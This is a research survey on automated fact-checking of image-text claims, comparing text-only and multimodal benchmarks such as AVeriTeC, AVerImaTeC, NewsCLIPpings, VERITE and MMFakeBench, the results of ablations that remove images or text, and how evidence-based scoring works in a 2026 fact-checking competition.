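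Schlichtkrull and colleagues criticise both datasets for other reasons. LIAR has no annotated evidence, while MultiFC's evidence includes material published after the claim. They also class MultiFC's claims as context-dependent, meaning a reader may need the original article to understand them. They illustrate context dependence with "unemployment is rising", which a fact-checker can't verify without knowing the country and period. Similarly, a fact-checker can't verify a claim like "this is the gunman" without the photograph it refers to.

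A dataset built from ClaimReview today can easily lose the pictures in the same way. ClaimReview's claim field holds only text, and Rothermel and colleagues found that only 13.3% of entries link to the place where the claim appeared. They had a language model search the fact-checkers' articles for the missing links, a step that a team can skip if it wants only text.

### The exclusion rule in AVeriTeC

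Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 English fact-checking articles. They removed 537 duplicates and 802 articles that were behind a paywall or no longer online, which left 6,661. Annotators then extracted the claims and wrote questions and answers that set out the evidence for each one. Other annotators, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from that evidence alone. The finished dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations.

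During extraction, the team discarded what they call multimodal claims, "where the type or the strategy inherently involves modalities beyond text". The guidelines in the appendix show how this worked. Annotators ticked one or more types for each claim, and two of the types concerned media:

- A *media publishing* claim requires the fact-checker to find the original source of an image, video or recording, which somebody may have doctored or taken out of context.
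- A *media analysis* claim requires reasoning about the media itself, such as whether a video really comes from a particular place.

Neither type went on to the next stage. This excluded real photographs with false captions, the most common kind of misleading image in the survey by Dufour and colleagues. The guidelines exclude opinions and predictions, such as oil price forecasts, at the same point.

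The rule allowed some claims that began as pictures or videos. A claim from a video could stay if people could understand and check it without watching the video. When the claim was an image with words on it, annotators transcribed them. Images and graphics also supplied 1.6% to 2.7% of the evidence, depending on the part of the dataset.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues give no reason for the rule. Their list of limitations covers language, scoring and the dating of evidence, but not the missing media. They do make the scope clear in the name AVeriTeC, which stands for the verification of textual claims. All three researchers later co-wrote the AVerImaTeC paper, so its criticism of text-only benchmarks is partly a criticism of their own earlier work.

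### How many claims the rule removed

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many claims the team dropped because of media. Subtracting 4,568 claims from 6,661 articles does not give that number, because one article can contain several claims and the team also dropped claims for other reasons, for example when annotators still disagreed about the verdict after a second round.

The closest thing to a count comes from the 2023 survey by Akhtar and colleagues, who include all three creators of AVeriTeC. They examined 9,255 claims from the AVeriTeC project and found that 28.68% (about 2,650) contained media or needed reasoning about media to check. This total consists of 20.07% with images, 8.06% with video and 0.55% with audio.

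The figure of 9,255 is about twice the size of the finished dataset, so it is presumably the number of claims before most of the discarding. If so, the rule removed up to 2,650 claims, and the other filters removed at least 2,000.

Both teams drew on ClaimReview, but the total of 28.68% is hard to reconcile with the 80% that Dufour and colleagues found. The AVeriTeC team deliberately included every claim that fact-checkers had rated true, while Dufour's team counted only false ones, but this difference can't explain most of the gap. If a quarter of the 9,255 claims were true and none of those involved media, the share involving media among the rest would be only 38%.

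The definitions probably matter more. A meme counts as media-based in the survey if it would lose its effect without the image. An AVeriTeC annotator could copy out the words on the same meme and treat them as a written claim. The 80% is a share of false claims that depend on media to make their point, while the 29% is probably closer to the share that nobody can check from words alone. Akhtar and colleagues write that a text-only model cannot fact-check the claims in their 29%.

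### Text-only benchmarks since 2025

Researchers have continued to build and use text-only benchmarks. AVeriTeC's second competition took place in 2025, and its organisers' report emphasises open-weight, reproducible and efficient systems. The competition did not move to image-text claims until 2026.

Rothermel and colleagues also describe a 2025 text-only benchmark by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues that is designed to be updated over time. Its prompts vary in difficulty and test whether a language model's answers are factual. Leaving out images is reasonable here because the benchmark tests what a model writes, not what people post. Other recent datasets limit claims to text but check them against evidence that includes images.

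Benchmarks of real claims may leave out media because of cost and access. For AVerImaTeC, Cao and colleagues had to discard 48 claims that annotators reported as invalid, mainly because regional restrictions kept the annotators from opening the images. Text is easier to copy and store, and it doesn't disappear when a platform deletes a post.

### What changes when image claims come back

AVerImaTeC follows AVeriTeC's annotation scheme closely, so the two are fairly easy to compare. The table shows each dataset's lowest and highest percentages across its training, development and test parts. A claim can have several types and need several methods, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

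| | AVeriTeC | AVerImaTeC |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of claim** | | |
| Event or property | 57.8–69.8% | 85.4–93.5% |
| Numerical | 21.8–33.7% | 1.4–3.9% |
| Causal | 10.8–11.9% | 0.7–5.7% |
| Quotation | 7.7–13.8% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Media analysis | Excluded | 14.5–30.1% |
| **Method of checking** | | |
| Written evidence | 78.8–88.6% | 84.7–89.5% |
| Reverse image search | Not listed | 50.2–67.3% |
| Image analysis | Not listed | 20.7–24.3% |
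| Numerical comparison | 19.0–30.6% | 1.4–3.3% |

Cao and colleagues say in their report on the 2026 competition that media analysis appeared "only infrequently" in AVeriTeC. The exclusion rule should have kept it out entirely, and the published breakdown of claim types does not list it. AVeriTeC's annotators could record that a fact-checker had traced the source of an image, but they had no option for reverse image search.

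The differences therefore come largely from how the teams selected and labelled claims. Cao and colleagues built part of AVerImaTeC from articles that the AVeriTeC team had filtered out. The comparison shows which skills a text-only benchmark fails to test, above all reverse image search, but it can't show how common these claims are online.

The image-text benchmark AVerImaTeC has almost no numerical claims, which make up between a fifth and a third of the text-only AVeriTeC. A team that worked only on image-text claims would have little reason to improve how its system compares statistics, so the newer benchmark does not replace the older one.

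Written evidence is about equally common in both. Even when a claim depends on a photo, the fact-checker usually reads some text, such as the caption on an earlier copy of the photo.

### A photograph of Kamala Harris

Cao and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a Facebook post from August 2020. The text said that a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents and that she "is not a black American". The annotators broke the check into five questions:

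1. When did somebody take the photograph? In 2016.
2. Were Harris's parents alive in 2016? Her mother had died in 2009.
3. Who is in the photograph? Harris is between two supporters, Suneil and Rohini Parulekar, at the 2016 Pratham gala.
4. What is Harris's ethnic background? Her parents are Jamaican and Indian.
5. Can somebody with such parents be a black American? Yes, because not all black people are African American.

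The first two answers together refute the claim about the photograph, since her mother could not have been there. The third refutes it independently by naming the people. The last two answers deal with the written claim about Harris's identity.

A text-only system would receive the words without the photograph. It could look up Harris's background and refute the written part, although the refutation partly depends on what "black American" means. It could also find out that her mother died in 2009, but Harris could easily have posed with both parents before then. The date contradicts the claim only if the system knows that the photograph is from 2016, and it can't learn this without the image.

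The system might still get the right overall verdict, because one false part is enough to refute the claim. It could even get full credit under the 2026 competition's rules, which accept a correct verdict if the system has found at least 30% of the reference evidence. Two of the five pieces of evidence, or 40%, are answers about Harris's background. A correct verdict on an image-text claim is therefore weak evidence that a system has checked the image.

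If the post had said only "Kamala Harris with her parents", the text-only system would have had nothing to refute.

### Can the claims be restated as text?

Arguably, many media-based claims don't need an image once someone has put them into words, since software can read the text on most images and transcribe speech.

Many claims that come with images can be checked from text alone. AVeriTeC's guidelines reproduce a meme that attributes to Michelle Obama the remark that white people are what's wrong with America. Once the words are transcribed, a fact-checker can investigate whether she said them without the picture. Another example in the AVeriTeC paper concerns an image of a *Time* magazine cover naming Rachel Levine woman of the year. The annotators recorded that the image came from a Facebook page labelled as satire, which is enough to address the claim in text.

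Cao and colleagues filtered out 14.7% of the image-text claims they had collected because the fact-checker had not used the image to check the claim. This is a rough and probably low estimate of how many claims could still be checked if restated as text, since a fact-checker may use an image without strictly needing it.

*RW-Post* (2026) describes another dataset of real posts. The team used a GPT model to remove claims that did not need the image, and annotators judged that images provided direct evidence in 87% of the remaining claims and were irrelevant in 8%. Because of this filtering, the figures can't show how often claims in ordinary posts don't need the image. The annotators also judged the image's role in the claim, which is different from whether a fact-checker needs it.

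Whether a claim survives restating depends on what is false about it:

- **Text-based images**, such as those with quotations, false statistics or written health advice, survive well.
- **Speech in a video** survives if the question is whether the statement is true. It doesn't survive if the question is whether the recording is genuine.
- **Fake headlines and screenshots** often survive, because a system can search for whether the news organisation published the story.
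- **Real images with false captions** mostly don't survive, even if the caption is written on the image.
- **Edited or AI-generated scenes** don't survive if the claim depends on whether the scene is real and there is no written report about it.

A more detailed description does not solve the problem with false captions. "A person falling from a high building" fits the Lahore photograph but also many others. In the Harris case, the description could be "a photograph from the 2016 Pratham gala shows Harris with her parents", which a text-only system could easily refute by finding the date of her mother's death. But whoever writes that sentence must already know where the photograph came from, and finding that out is the hard part of the check.

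Claims about where an image was taken are also hard to check from text alone. *M4FC* (2025) introduces a task in which a system compares an image with maps and satellite pictures to decide whether the image shows a proposed location. A written description could replace the image only if it included every detail that might matter, such as the angle of a road or the shape of a roof.

Restating a claim is also a task in itself, and *M4FC* requires systems to work out a checkable claim from a screenshot of a post. In AVeriTeC, people did this with the fact-checker's article in front of them. If a claim was too vague, the guidelines required them to use the more specific version investigated in the article. A system working on new posts has no such article, so it could do worse than its AVeriTeC score suggests, even on memes that are easy to read.

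A better version of the objection applies to the evidence instead of the claim. The winning team in the 2026 competition submitted only written evidence, and evaluators often thought that adding the claim's images was unnecessary. *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims* (Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its search method based on whether a question concerns the text or the image, but reaches its verdict from written evidence alone.

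These systems suggest that the image matters most during the search. Once a reverse image search has found a page identifying a photograph's source, a language model can often finish the check from text. Text-only benchmarks may therefore test reasonably well how a system reasons from evidence, while leaving out an important way of finding it.

### How much a text-only score can reveal

Suppose a system gets a proportion *a*<sub>text</sub> of written claims right and a proportion *a*<sub>media</sub> of media-based claims right. If media-based claims make up a share *m* of everything it has to check, its overall accuracy is

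*A* = (1 − *m*) · *a*<sub>text</sub> + *m* · *a*<sub>media</sub>

A text-only benchmark measures only *a*<sub>text</sub>. With a score of 0.75 and *m* = 0.8, the formula becomes *A* = 0.15 + 0.8 · *a*<sub>media</sub>. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 0.15, if the system gets every media-based claim wrong, to 0.95, if it gets them all right. The width of this range always equals *m*.

Setting *m* to 0.8 assumes that the system will see the same mix of claims as the fact-checkers in the survey, which might be true for a tool that helps them but not for one that monitors speeches in parliament. It also assumes, too pessimistically, that a text-only score gives no information about performance on any media-based claim, including memes that software can read. If *m* covers only claims that nobody can check from words alone, the 29% from Akhtar and colleagues is a better starting point,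 and the range narrows to between 0.53 and 0.82.

Both ranges also assume the system does as well on written claims in real use as on the benchmark. This is doubtful for FEVER, whose claims are artificial, and more plausible for AVeriTeC.

The bottom of each range is unlikely if the score counts only verdicts. Fact-checkers mostly choose false claims, so a system that answered "refuted" every time would correctly label 78.1% of the claims in AVerImaTeC's test set. Very low results are more plausible if the score also requires evidence, because a system can't guess where a photograph came from.

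For researchers who want to know which of two systems is better, the difference in overall accuracy is

(1 − *m*) · *d*<sub>text</sub> + *m* · *d*<sub>media</sub>

where each *d* is the first system's lead on that kind of claim. Suppose the first system is 10 percentage points ahead on written claims. With *m* = 0.8, this adds only 2 points to its overall lead, and it would be the worse system overall if it were more than 2.5 points behind on media-based claims. With *m* = 0.29, it would have to be more than about 24 points behind. A text-only benchmark could therefore easily pick the wrong system if most claims need the image, but would do so much less often if most of them can be restated as text.

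## Tests that remove the image or the text

A benchmark can include an image with every claim without testing whether a system uses the image. Researchers usually check this with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the input and measure how much the score falls. If a system does just as well without the images, its score is not evidence that it can use them.

Several well-known image-text benchmarks fail this check, and others pass it for a poor reason. The systems below mostly classify an image and its caption using only those two inputs, unlike systems that check real claims against web evidence.

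### Two ways to remove an image

Researchers can train one model on images and captions and another on captions alone, then compare them. Or they can train a single model on both and remove the images only during testing. The first method shows how much a model can learn from just the captions. The second takes less compute, but the model then gets inputs unlike any it trained on and may do badly for that reason alone.

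With either method, the result depends on the model as well as the benchmark. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 11 vision-language models with text that contradicted a picture. The models often followed the text even when the picture was clear, and their performance dropped by an average of more than 48% after one round of persuasion. A model that favors text in this way might score almost as well without the images, even on a benchmark whose answers depend on them.

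### Mismatched pairs and the similarity shortcut

Labelling real falsehoods is slow, so many benchmarks contain artificial ones. NewsCLIPpings takes 42,680 genuine image-caption pairs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, then makes an equal number of false pairs by replacing either the image or the caption with another genuine one. Software chooses a replacement that resembles the original, for example because it shows the same person or a similar scene.

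NewsCLIPpings does very well in tests that remove the image or the caption, because models score far above chance only when they have both. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained models on one version of the dataset, where guessing would score 50%. Models given only captions scored 50.0%, those given only images scored 53.7%, and those given both scored about 84%.

But a model can need both inputs without checking whether the caption is true. In a later paper from the same group, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. For an image vector **v** and a caption vector **t**, the similarity is

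*s* = (**v** · **t**) / (|**v**| |**t**|)

A classifier given only the similarity score for each pair got 80.7% of pairs right. The median similarity was 0.27 for genuine pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones. This gap comes from how the benchmark is made. A news caption describes its own photograph, and even a well-chosen replacement usually fits a little less well. The classifier can therefore label poorly fitting pairs false without any information about the events.

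Adding five more similarities, based on images and text from the web, raised accuracy to 90.0%. The researchers then tested the same classifier on genuine photographs with real false captions, which typically gave the wrong person, date or event. It caught only 12.4% of these captions, and its overall accuracy at separating them from true ones was 51.2%. Real false captions tend to fit their pictures almost as well as true ones do, with a median similarity of 0.29 compared with 0.31. The classifier would probably miss the Lahore photograph too, since a picture of somebody falling from a high building fits a caption about 9/11.

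### When one input beats two

The training data for COSMOS also contain mismatched pairs, made by combining captions with random images. Its test set uses real pairs, 850 from Snopes and 850 from news organisations. In the original test, each image came with a second caption, which often gave away the answer. For example, the second caption for a picture of a "trampoline bridge" in Paris explained that the bridge was a concept design for a competition. In *Synthetic Misinformers*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) left out the second captions and found that text-only models could beat models that also received the image.

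The VERITE paper found a larger gap. The best text-only model scored 72.6% on COSMOS, while models trained on the same data but also given the images scored 66.9% or 61.8%, depending on how they combined the two inputs. The training data paired news photographs with misleading captions that people posted on Reddit. After training on NewsCLIPpings instead, the text-only model scored 50.0% and the best model with images scored 52.6%. The captions in COSMOS therefore contain useful cues, but a model has to learn them from suitable examples.

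One likely cue is writing style, since the false captions come from a fact-checking site and the true ones from news organisations. Many of the images also contribute little. Papadopoulos and colleagues sampled 200 COSMOS pairs and found that in 41% the image merely illustrated the subject, as in a claim about dead people turning up to vote. Many of these would probably fail Dufour and colleagues' material relevance test.

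A widely used set of tweets has the opposite bias. Images alone gave 83.7% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for text alone and at most 80.5% for the two together. Its creators designed it for verifying images, and many of the pictures are edited or digitally created. Its 1,090 test tweets share only 104 images. An image-only model classifies all tweets with the same picture alike, so each picture accounts for about one percentage point of accuracy on average. The 3.2-point lead over the best combined result could therefore come from about three pictures.

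### How VERITE blocks single-input answers

Papadopoulos and colleagues built the VERITE benchmark to prevent this. They started with 338 fact checks from Snopes and Reuters, each of which supplied an image, a false caption and a true one. For 324 of the true captions, they also found a misleading replacement image. One photograph shows a railway bridge that collapsed in the Murmansk region of Russia in June 2020. It appears once with that description and once with the claim that the bridge collapsed in 2022, during the war in Ukraine. The true description also appears with a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile.

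A system has to sort the 1,000 pairs into true, miscaptioned and out of context, and the repetition limits how well it can do this from the caption or the image alone. A perfect caption-only system could recognise all 338 false captions, but it could not tell whether a true caption had the right image. It would do best to call the remaining 662 pairs true, which would be correct for 338 of them and give an overall accuracy of 67.6%. By the same reasoning, an image-only system could reach at most 66.2%.

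Actual models scored far below those limits. The best caption-only model reached 43.7% accuracy and the best image-only model 37.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The best model with both inputs reached 52.1%, so the images clearly helped.

The researchers also rewrote the captions in a common style and removed giveaway words such as "supposedly", but some cues remained. When they tested only true and false captions for the same images, a text-only model scored 64.8%, while models that also received the images scored 64.5% and 58.4%.

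### Bias in individual posts

Fakeddit contains about 680,000 Reddit posts that have both an image and a caption, labelled in bulk instead of post by post. In the VERITE paper's tests, accuracy was 90.9% with captions alone, 90.1% with images alone, and 95.1% with both. A model can therefore do very well on Fakeddit with only one of the two inputs. The labels are also an imprecise measure of misinformation, since roughly 40% of a sample of 300 posts were funny memes, visual jokes and similar material.

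MMFakeBench deliberately mixes three sources of falsehood. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, describe 11,000 pairs, divided as follows:

- **False text (30%)**, such as rumours from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences from FEVER and rumours written by ChatGPT. Each has a supporting image, which may be AI-generated.
- **False images (10%)**, either edited in Photoshop or AI-generated, with accurate text. In one, the Queen's face appears in the Thames.
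- **Mismatches (30%)**, some taken from NewsCLIPpings and others made by editing the text or image.
- **Real pairs (30%)** from existing collections of photographs and captions.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to measure bias separately for each post in Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. Their first measure compares an image-only model, a text-only model and a model that uses both. The second traces how strongly the image and the text influence a vision-language model's answer. The third estimates how the prediction would change without particular parts of the image or text. The results are then combined by a vote to classify the post as image-biased, text-biased or balanced.

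The first measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Let *V* be the number of inputs a model receives if its answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The credit for each input is

*φ*<sub>image</sub> = ½[*V*(image) + *V*(both) − *V*(text)]

*φ*<sub>text</sub> = ½[*V*(text) + *V*(both) − *V*(image)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *V*(image) − *V*(text), so a post counts as balanced if the two single-input models are both right or both wrong. The balanced group therefore includes both posts that can be classified from either input alone and posts that need both inputs, although only the second kind tests whether a system can combine image and text. On Fakeddit, where either input alone gives about 90% accuracy, 85% of posts counted as balanced.

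Human annotators judged 300 posts from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench. They rated 75% of the Fakeddit posts balanced, 15% image-biased and 10% text-biased. The figures for MMFakeBench were 74%, 13% and 13%. These judgements are compatible with the ablation results, because people may see both the image and the text as relevant to a post that a model can classify from only one of them.

The vote agreed with the annotators on 79.3% of Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of MMFakeBench posts. This is only modestly better than labelling every post "balanced", which would have scored about 75% and 74%. None of the three measures reached that baseline alone. The results also depended on which detection models the measures used. Replacing the model that combined images and text lowered agreement on MMFakeBench from 83.3% to 60%.

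### Two studies with opposite results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* that text matters much more than images. They tested five detectors on GossipCop, which covers entertainment news, and on posts from Weibo and Twitter. In some tests they replaced each image with a white square or each text with blank padding. In others they swapped in the image or text from another post.

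Accuracy fell far more when the researchers removed or swapped the text than when they changed the image, which in most cases made no significant difference. They attribute this to the text usually covering the whole story, while the image shows one scene from it.

They also used entropy to measure how much an image reduced the uncertainty of a prediction. Entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when two possible answers are equally likely. For a basic detector, the reduction was 0.035 on GossipCop, 0.076 on Weibo and 0.143 on Twitter. Because entropy measures confidence rather than accuracy, an image that made the detector confidently wrong would also count as informative.

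Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, found the reverse in a much larger study. On each of three benchmarks, they trained every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three classifiers and three ways of merging the inputs. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image or text into numbers. They then removed either the image or the text at test time. The table gives average accuracy, with the losses in percentage points.

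| | Both inputs | Without images | Without text | Loss from removing images | Loss from removing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 88.3% | 61.7% | 79.8% | 26.62 | 8.52 |
| MMFakeBench | 76.6% | 66.6% | 71.3% | 10.01 | 5.33 |
| VLDBench | 63.9% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 14.17 | 3.49 |

These losses probably overstate how much information only the images can supply. VLDBench pairs news articles with images, and accuracy on it without the images is no better than a coin toss. A model trained on the text alone could score at least 50% just by always giving the more common answer. Some of the 14-point loss must therefore come from removing an input that the model was trained to use.

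MMFakeBench has a similar problem. Since 70% of its image-text pairs are false, a system that always answered "false" would score about 70%. That is higher than the average model's score without images, and less than seven points below the average model's score with both the image and the text.

### Why the results differ

The source of the images is an important difference between datasets. Removing images causes by far the largest loss on MiRAGeNews, which combines AI-generated and real news. A classifier can learn to recognise traces of an image generator without assessing whether the story is true.

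Part of MMFakeBench allows the same shortcut. An altered Wikipedia sentence may be paired with an AI-generated illustration, while the real pairs come from ordinary photo collections. Only the sentence is false, but a model could identify the fake pair from traces of AI generation in the illustration. Removing the image would then lower the score even though the claim can be refuted without it. GossipCop and the Weibo and Twitter sets contain far fewer of these cues because they date from 2020 or earlier, before AI image generators were in wide use.

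Sharma and Patil also tested each model on the benchmarks it had not trained on. Average accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 57.8%, depending on the pair of benchmarks. Much of what the models learned was evidently specific to the benchmark they trained on. That fits the idea that they relied on traces of how each benchmark was made, although the benchmarks also differ in subject and type of falsehood.

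The results also depend on how the text is processed. Sharma and Patil cut every text to 64 tokens, about 50 words. This hardly affects a short caption, but it removes most of a news article, including details that could make the text more informative than the picture. They also kept the encoders fixed instead of adapting them to the task.

The choice of model can change the result even on the same benchmark. On MMFakeBench, the average loss from removing images ranged from 3.8 to 17.1 points, depending on the classifier and how it merged the inputs. With two of the nine combinations, removing text lowered scores slightly more than removing images did. Wang and colleagues also found text more useful than images on a Twitter collection, which appears to be the one on which an image-only model did best in the VERITE paper. Their basic detector scored only 66% on that collection with both inputs,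 so it may have made poor use of the images.

### From benchmarks to misinformation in circulation

An ablation can reveal that a benchmark is easy to solve without one of its inputs, as with COSMOS and Fakeddit. It can't show how much online misinformation depends on images, because the designers decide what the benchmark contains. If removing images costs *L*<sub>*k*</sub> points on items of type *k*, and those items make up a share *w*<sub>*k*</sub> of the benchmark, the overall loss is

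*L* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *L*<sub>*k*</sub>

Suppose the loss is 30 points for AI-generated images and 5 for everything else. The overall loss would be 10 points on a benchmark with 20% AI images and 25 points on one with 80%, even if the models and the posts people see were the same. So the 26.62-point loss on MiRAGeNews and the small losses on GossipCop and Weibo aren't evidence for or against the claim that most misinformation relies on images.

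Removing the image may lower a system's score only slightly, even when the image is the only thing wrong with the post. A system with no web access and no memory of the Lahore photograph could not work out where it came from. It would probably accept the post with or without the picture, so removing the picture would not lower its score. The score of a system with reverse image search could drop a great deal.

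## Tests in which systems must find evidence on the web

A benchmark can measure how much reverse image search helps only if it lets systems search. AVerImaTeC, the dataset that Cao and colleagues built to fill the gap they describe, is the best-documented test of this kind for images. In the first experiments, systems could usually reach a sensible verdict when given evidence that people had collected, but they mostly failed to find such evidence themselves. The best systems of 2026 do much better but still fail on nearly half of the claims.

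### What AVerImaTeC contains

Cao and colleagues started with 2,353 fact-checking articles, 210 of which were no longer accessible, and ended up with 1,297 image-text claims. Nearly a quarter of the claims have more than one image. Annotators turned each fact check into about three questions and answers, and 62.5% of the questions concern an image. Answers had to cite a web page published before the claim, unless they came from looking at the image alone.

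The date rule stops a system from finding the fact check and copying its verdict. It also removes a lot of material that a fact-checker working a week after the post could use. For *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) searched for news articles about 5,704 X posts with images, and 49.9% of the articles they collected were newer than the post.

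To test the annotations, a different group of annotators reworked 100 claims. The usual summary of their agreement on verdicts is a kappa of 0.742, which comes from the formula

*κ* = (*P* − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

where *P* is the share of claims on which the two groups agreed, and 1/4 is how often they would agree if they picked at random among the four possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence). A kappa of 0.742 therefore means agreement on about 81% of claims. But most of the claims are false, so annotators who lean towards "refuted" will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, which allows for this, was only 0.450.

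The second group also recovered 74.7% of the original questions and answers. There is often more than one way to check a claim, so even a very good system will probably not match all of the reference evidence.

AVerImaTeC has no video and leaves out claims with manipulated images. Most of the remaining claims pair real pictures with false descriptions, for which reverse image search works best. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle AI-generated images.

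### Why a correct verdict is not enough

One claim in *RW-Post* is that a photograph shows 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact, the reference system for that dataset, correctly called the claim false. Its two pieces of evidence were a search page for stock photos of death row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign. The human fact-checkers had found the original caption, which identifies the event as a 2004 sentencing rally of convicted criminals in Wenzhou. Scoring only the verdict would give AgentFact full marks for this claim, even though its evidence did not include the caption.

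Lucky answers of this kind are easy to produce on AVerImaTeC, where 78.1% of the test claims have the verdict "refuted". Its main score therefore depends on evidence as well. In the 2026 competition, the scoring worked as follows:

1. The system submits a verdict, a justification and up to ten pieces of evidence that count.
2. A language model compares these with the reference evidence, which consists of the annotators' answers rewritten as statements, such as "the photograph was published in 2016".
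3. If a reference statement includes an image, the model also rates how similar the system's image is on a scale from 0 to 10. Below 8, the match does not count.
4. The evidence score is the share of reference statements that the system found.
5. The verdict counts only if it is correct and the evidence score is at least 0.3.

For *N* claims, the overall score is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

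where *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the verdict on claim *i* is correct, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the evidence score reaches the threshold, and both are otherwise 0. The threshold is fairly lenient for a claim with three reference statements, since one match is enough. With four statements, the system needs two.

In *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, Jung, Yoon and Park (2026) show how much the evidence condition matters. They ran their system with several language models on the 152 development claims, 92.8% of which are refuted. The table compares some of their results with those of a program that always answers "refuted" and submits no evidence.

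| | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 92.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 90.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 76.3% | 27.2% |

On plain accuracy, the constant answer beats every model and the top two models tie. The evidence condition puts ten points between those two.

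It doesn't completely solve the problem, however. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 70% of the correct verdicts had enough evidence. If about 70% of all claims had enough evidence, a program that used this system's evidence and always answered "refuted" would score about 65%, slightly more than the real system. So the score on the development claims largely measures how well a system finds evidence. Verdicts matter more on the test set, where 13.9% of claims are supported. But Ullrich and Drchal, whose AIC CTU system took part in the competition, still warn that the excess of refuted claims makes the score a problematic guide to real use.

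### Evidence supplied and evidence found

Cao and colleagues tested simple baseline systems that write questions about a claim, choose a tool to answer each one, and then give a verdict. The tools are reverse image search, text search for pages or pictures, and a model that answers questions from the image. The range in the middle column covers three ways of writing the questions: all at once, one at a time as answers come in, and a mix of the two.

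| Models | Score with the reference evidence | Score with the system's own search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.13–0.17 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL | 0.78 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.64 | 0.12–0.15 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaVA | 0.55 | 0.08–0.11 | Not reported |

Gemini's fall from 0.82 to at most 0.17 is the strongest result in favour of testing search, but these scores do not measure verdict accuracy alone. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence also meets a threshold. Evidence supplied by annotators meets it automatically, whereas a system that has to search can reach the right verdict and still score zero because it found too little. The score of 0.02 without search is low for the same reason, since the system had to answer "no answer could be found" to every question that needed the web and could hardly ever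 meet the threshold.

The scores with reference evidence are also less impressive than they look, because always answering "refuted" would score 0.78. Gemini did distinguish between supported and refuted claims, judging 92% of the supported ones and 84% of the refuted ones correctly. The Qwen pair had the same overall score as the constant answer and was right on only 47% of the supported claims. No baseline recognised any of the claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but the test set contains only about seven of these.

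### Why the searches failed

For about 13% of the images, reverse image search found no web page from before the claim. Some of these images may have been new, and others may have been online but missing from the search engine's index. Ullrich and Drchal's system, which used Google Lens, often got no results for older claims, such as those from 2022, or for images with graphic content. The missing results for graphic images matter because violent and disturbing pictures are common in false posts about wars and attacks.

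Software also can't read some of the pages it finds. Facebook and Instagram block automated reading, and Ullrich and Drchal discarded results from such sites. In the collection of pages that the organisers prepared for the 2026 competition, software could extract text from only 64% of the addresses that text search found for the test claims, and from 80% of those that reverse image search found. A person with a browser and an account could open many of the rest.

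The baselines also chose tools poorly. With one method of writing questions, the Qwen pair sent 30% of them to the tool that uses only the image, more often than human fact-checkers would. That tool can't identify a photograph's location or date unless the image shows it or the model learned it from its training data. Cao and colleagues found a few correct answers that probably came from training data.

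With the mixed method, Gemini's questions matched the annotators' more closely than Gemma's did, but Gemini found less of the reference evidence because the search tool could not answer many of its questions. About 40% of Gemini's questions relied on reverse image search, and the search results could not answer 63% of those. Gemma asked fewer questions of this kind and got answers to about two thirds of them.

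### The 2026 competition

Fourteen teams entered the development phase of the competition and six took part in the final test. Cao and colleagues supplied a collection of pages for each claim so that teams would not have to pay for commercial search. Test claims came with an average of about 2,200 web addresses from text search, but only about 28 from reverse image search.

This was easier than searching the open web, because the collection included the pages that the annotators had used. Some of the search queries even came from the reference questions and answers. The organisers also added distractors by searching for similar people, places and events. Since the baseline scored only 0.11 with this collection, no better than with live search in 2025, having the right pages nearby was evidently not enough. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a different language model did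 the scoring.)

| Team | Main model | Reference evidence found | Human rating of coverage, 0 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 4.0 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 3.5 | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 33% | 3.84 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 27% | 2.36 | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28% | 1.9 | 0.2358 |
| fv | Not reported | 16% | Not rated | 0.1591 |
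| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | Not rated | 0.1136 |

The top two teams' scores differ by three claims out of 352, so their order means little. Both teams scored far higher than the rest, and every team beat the baseline.

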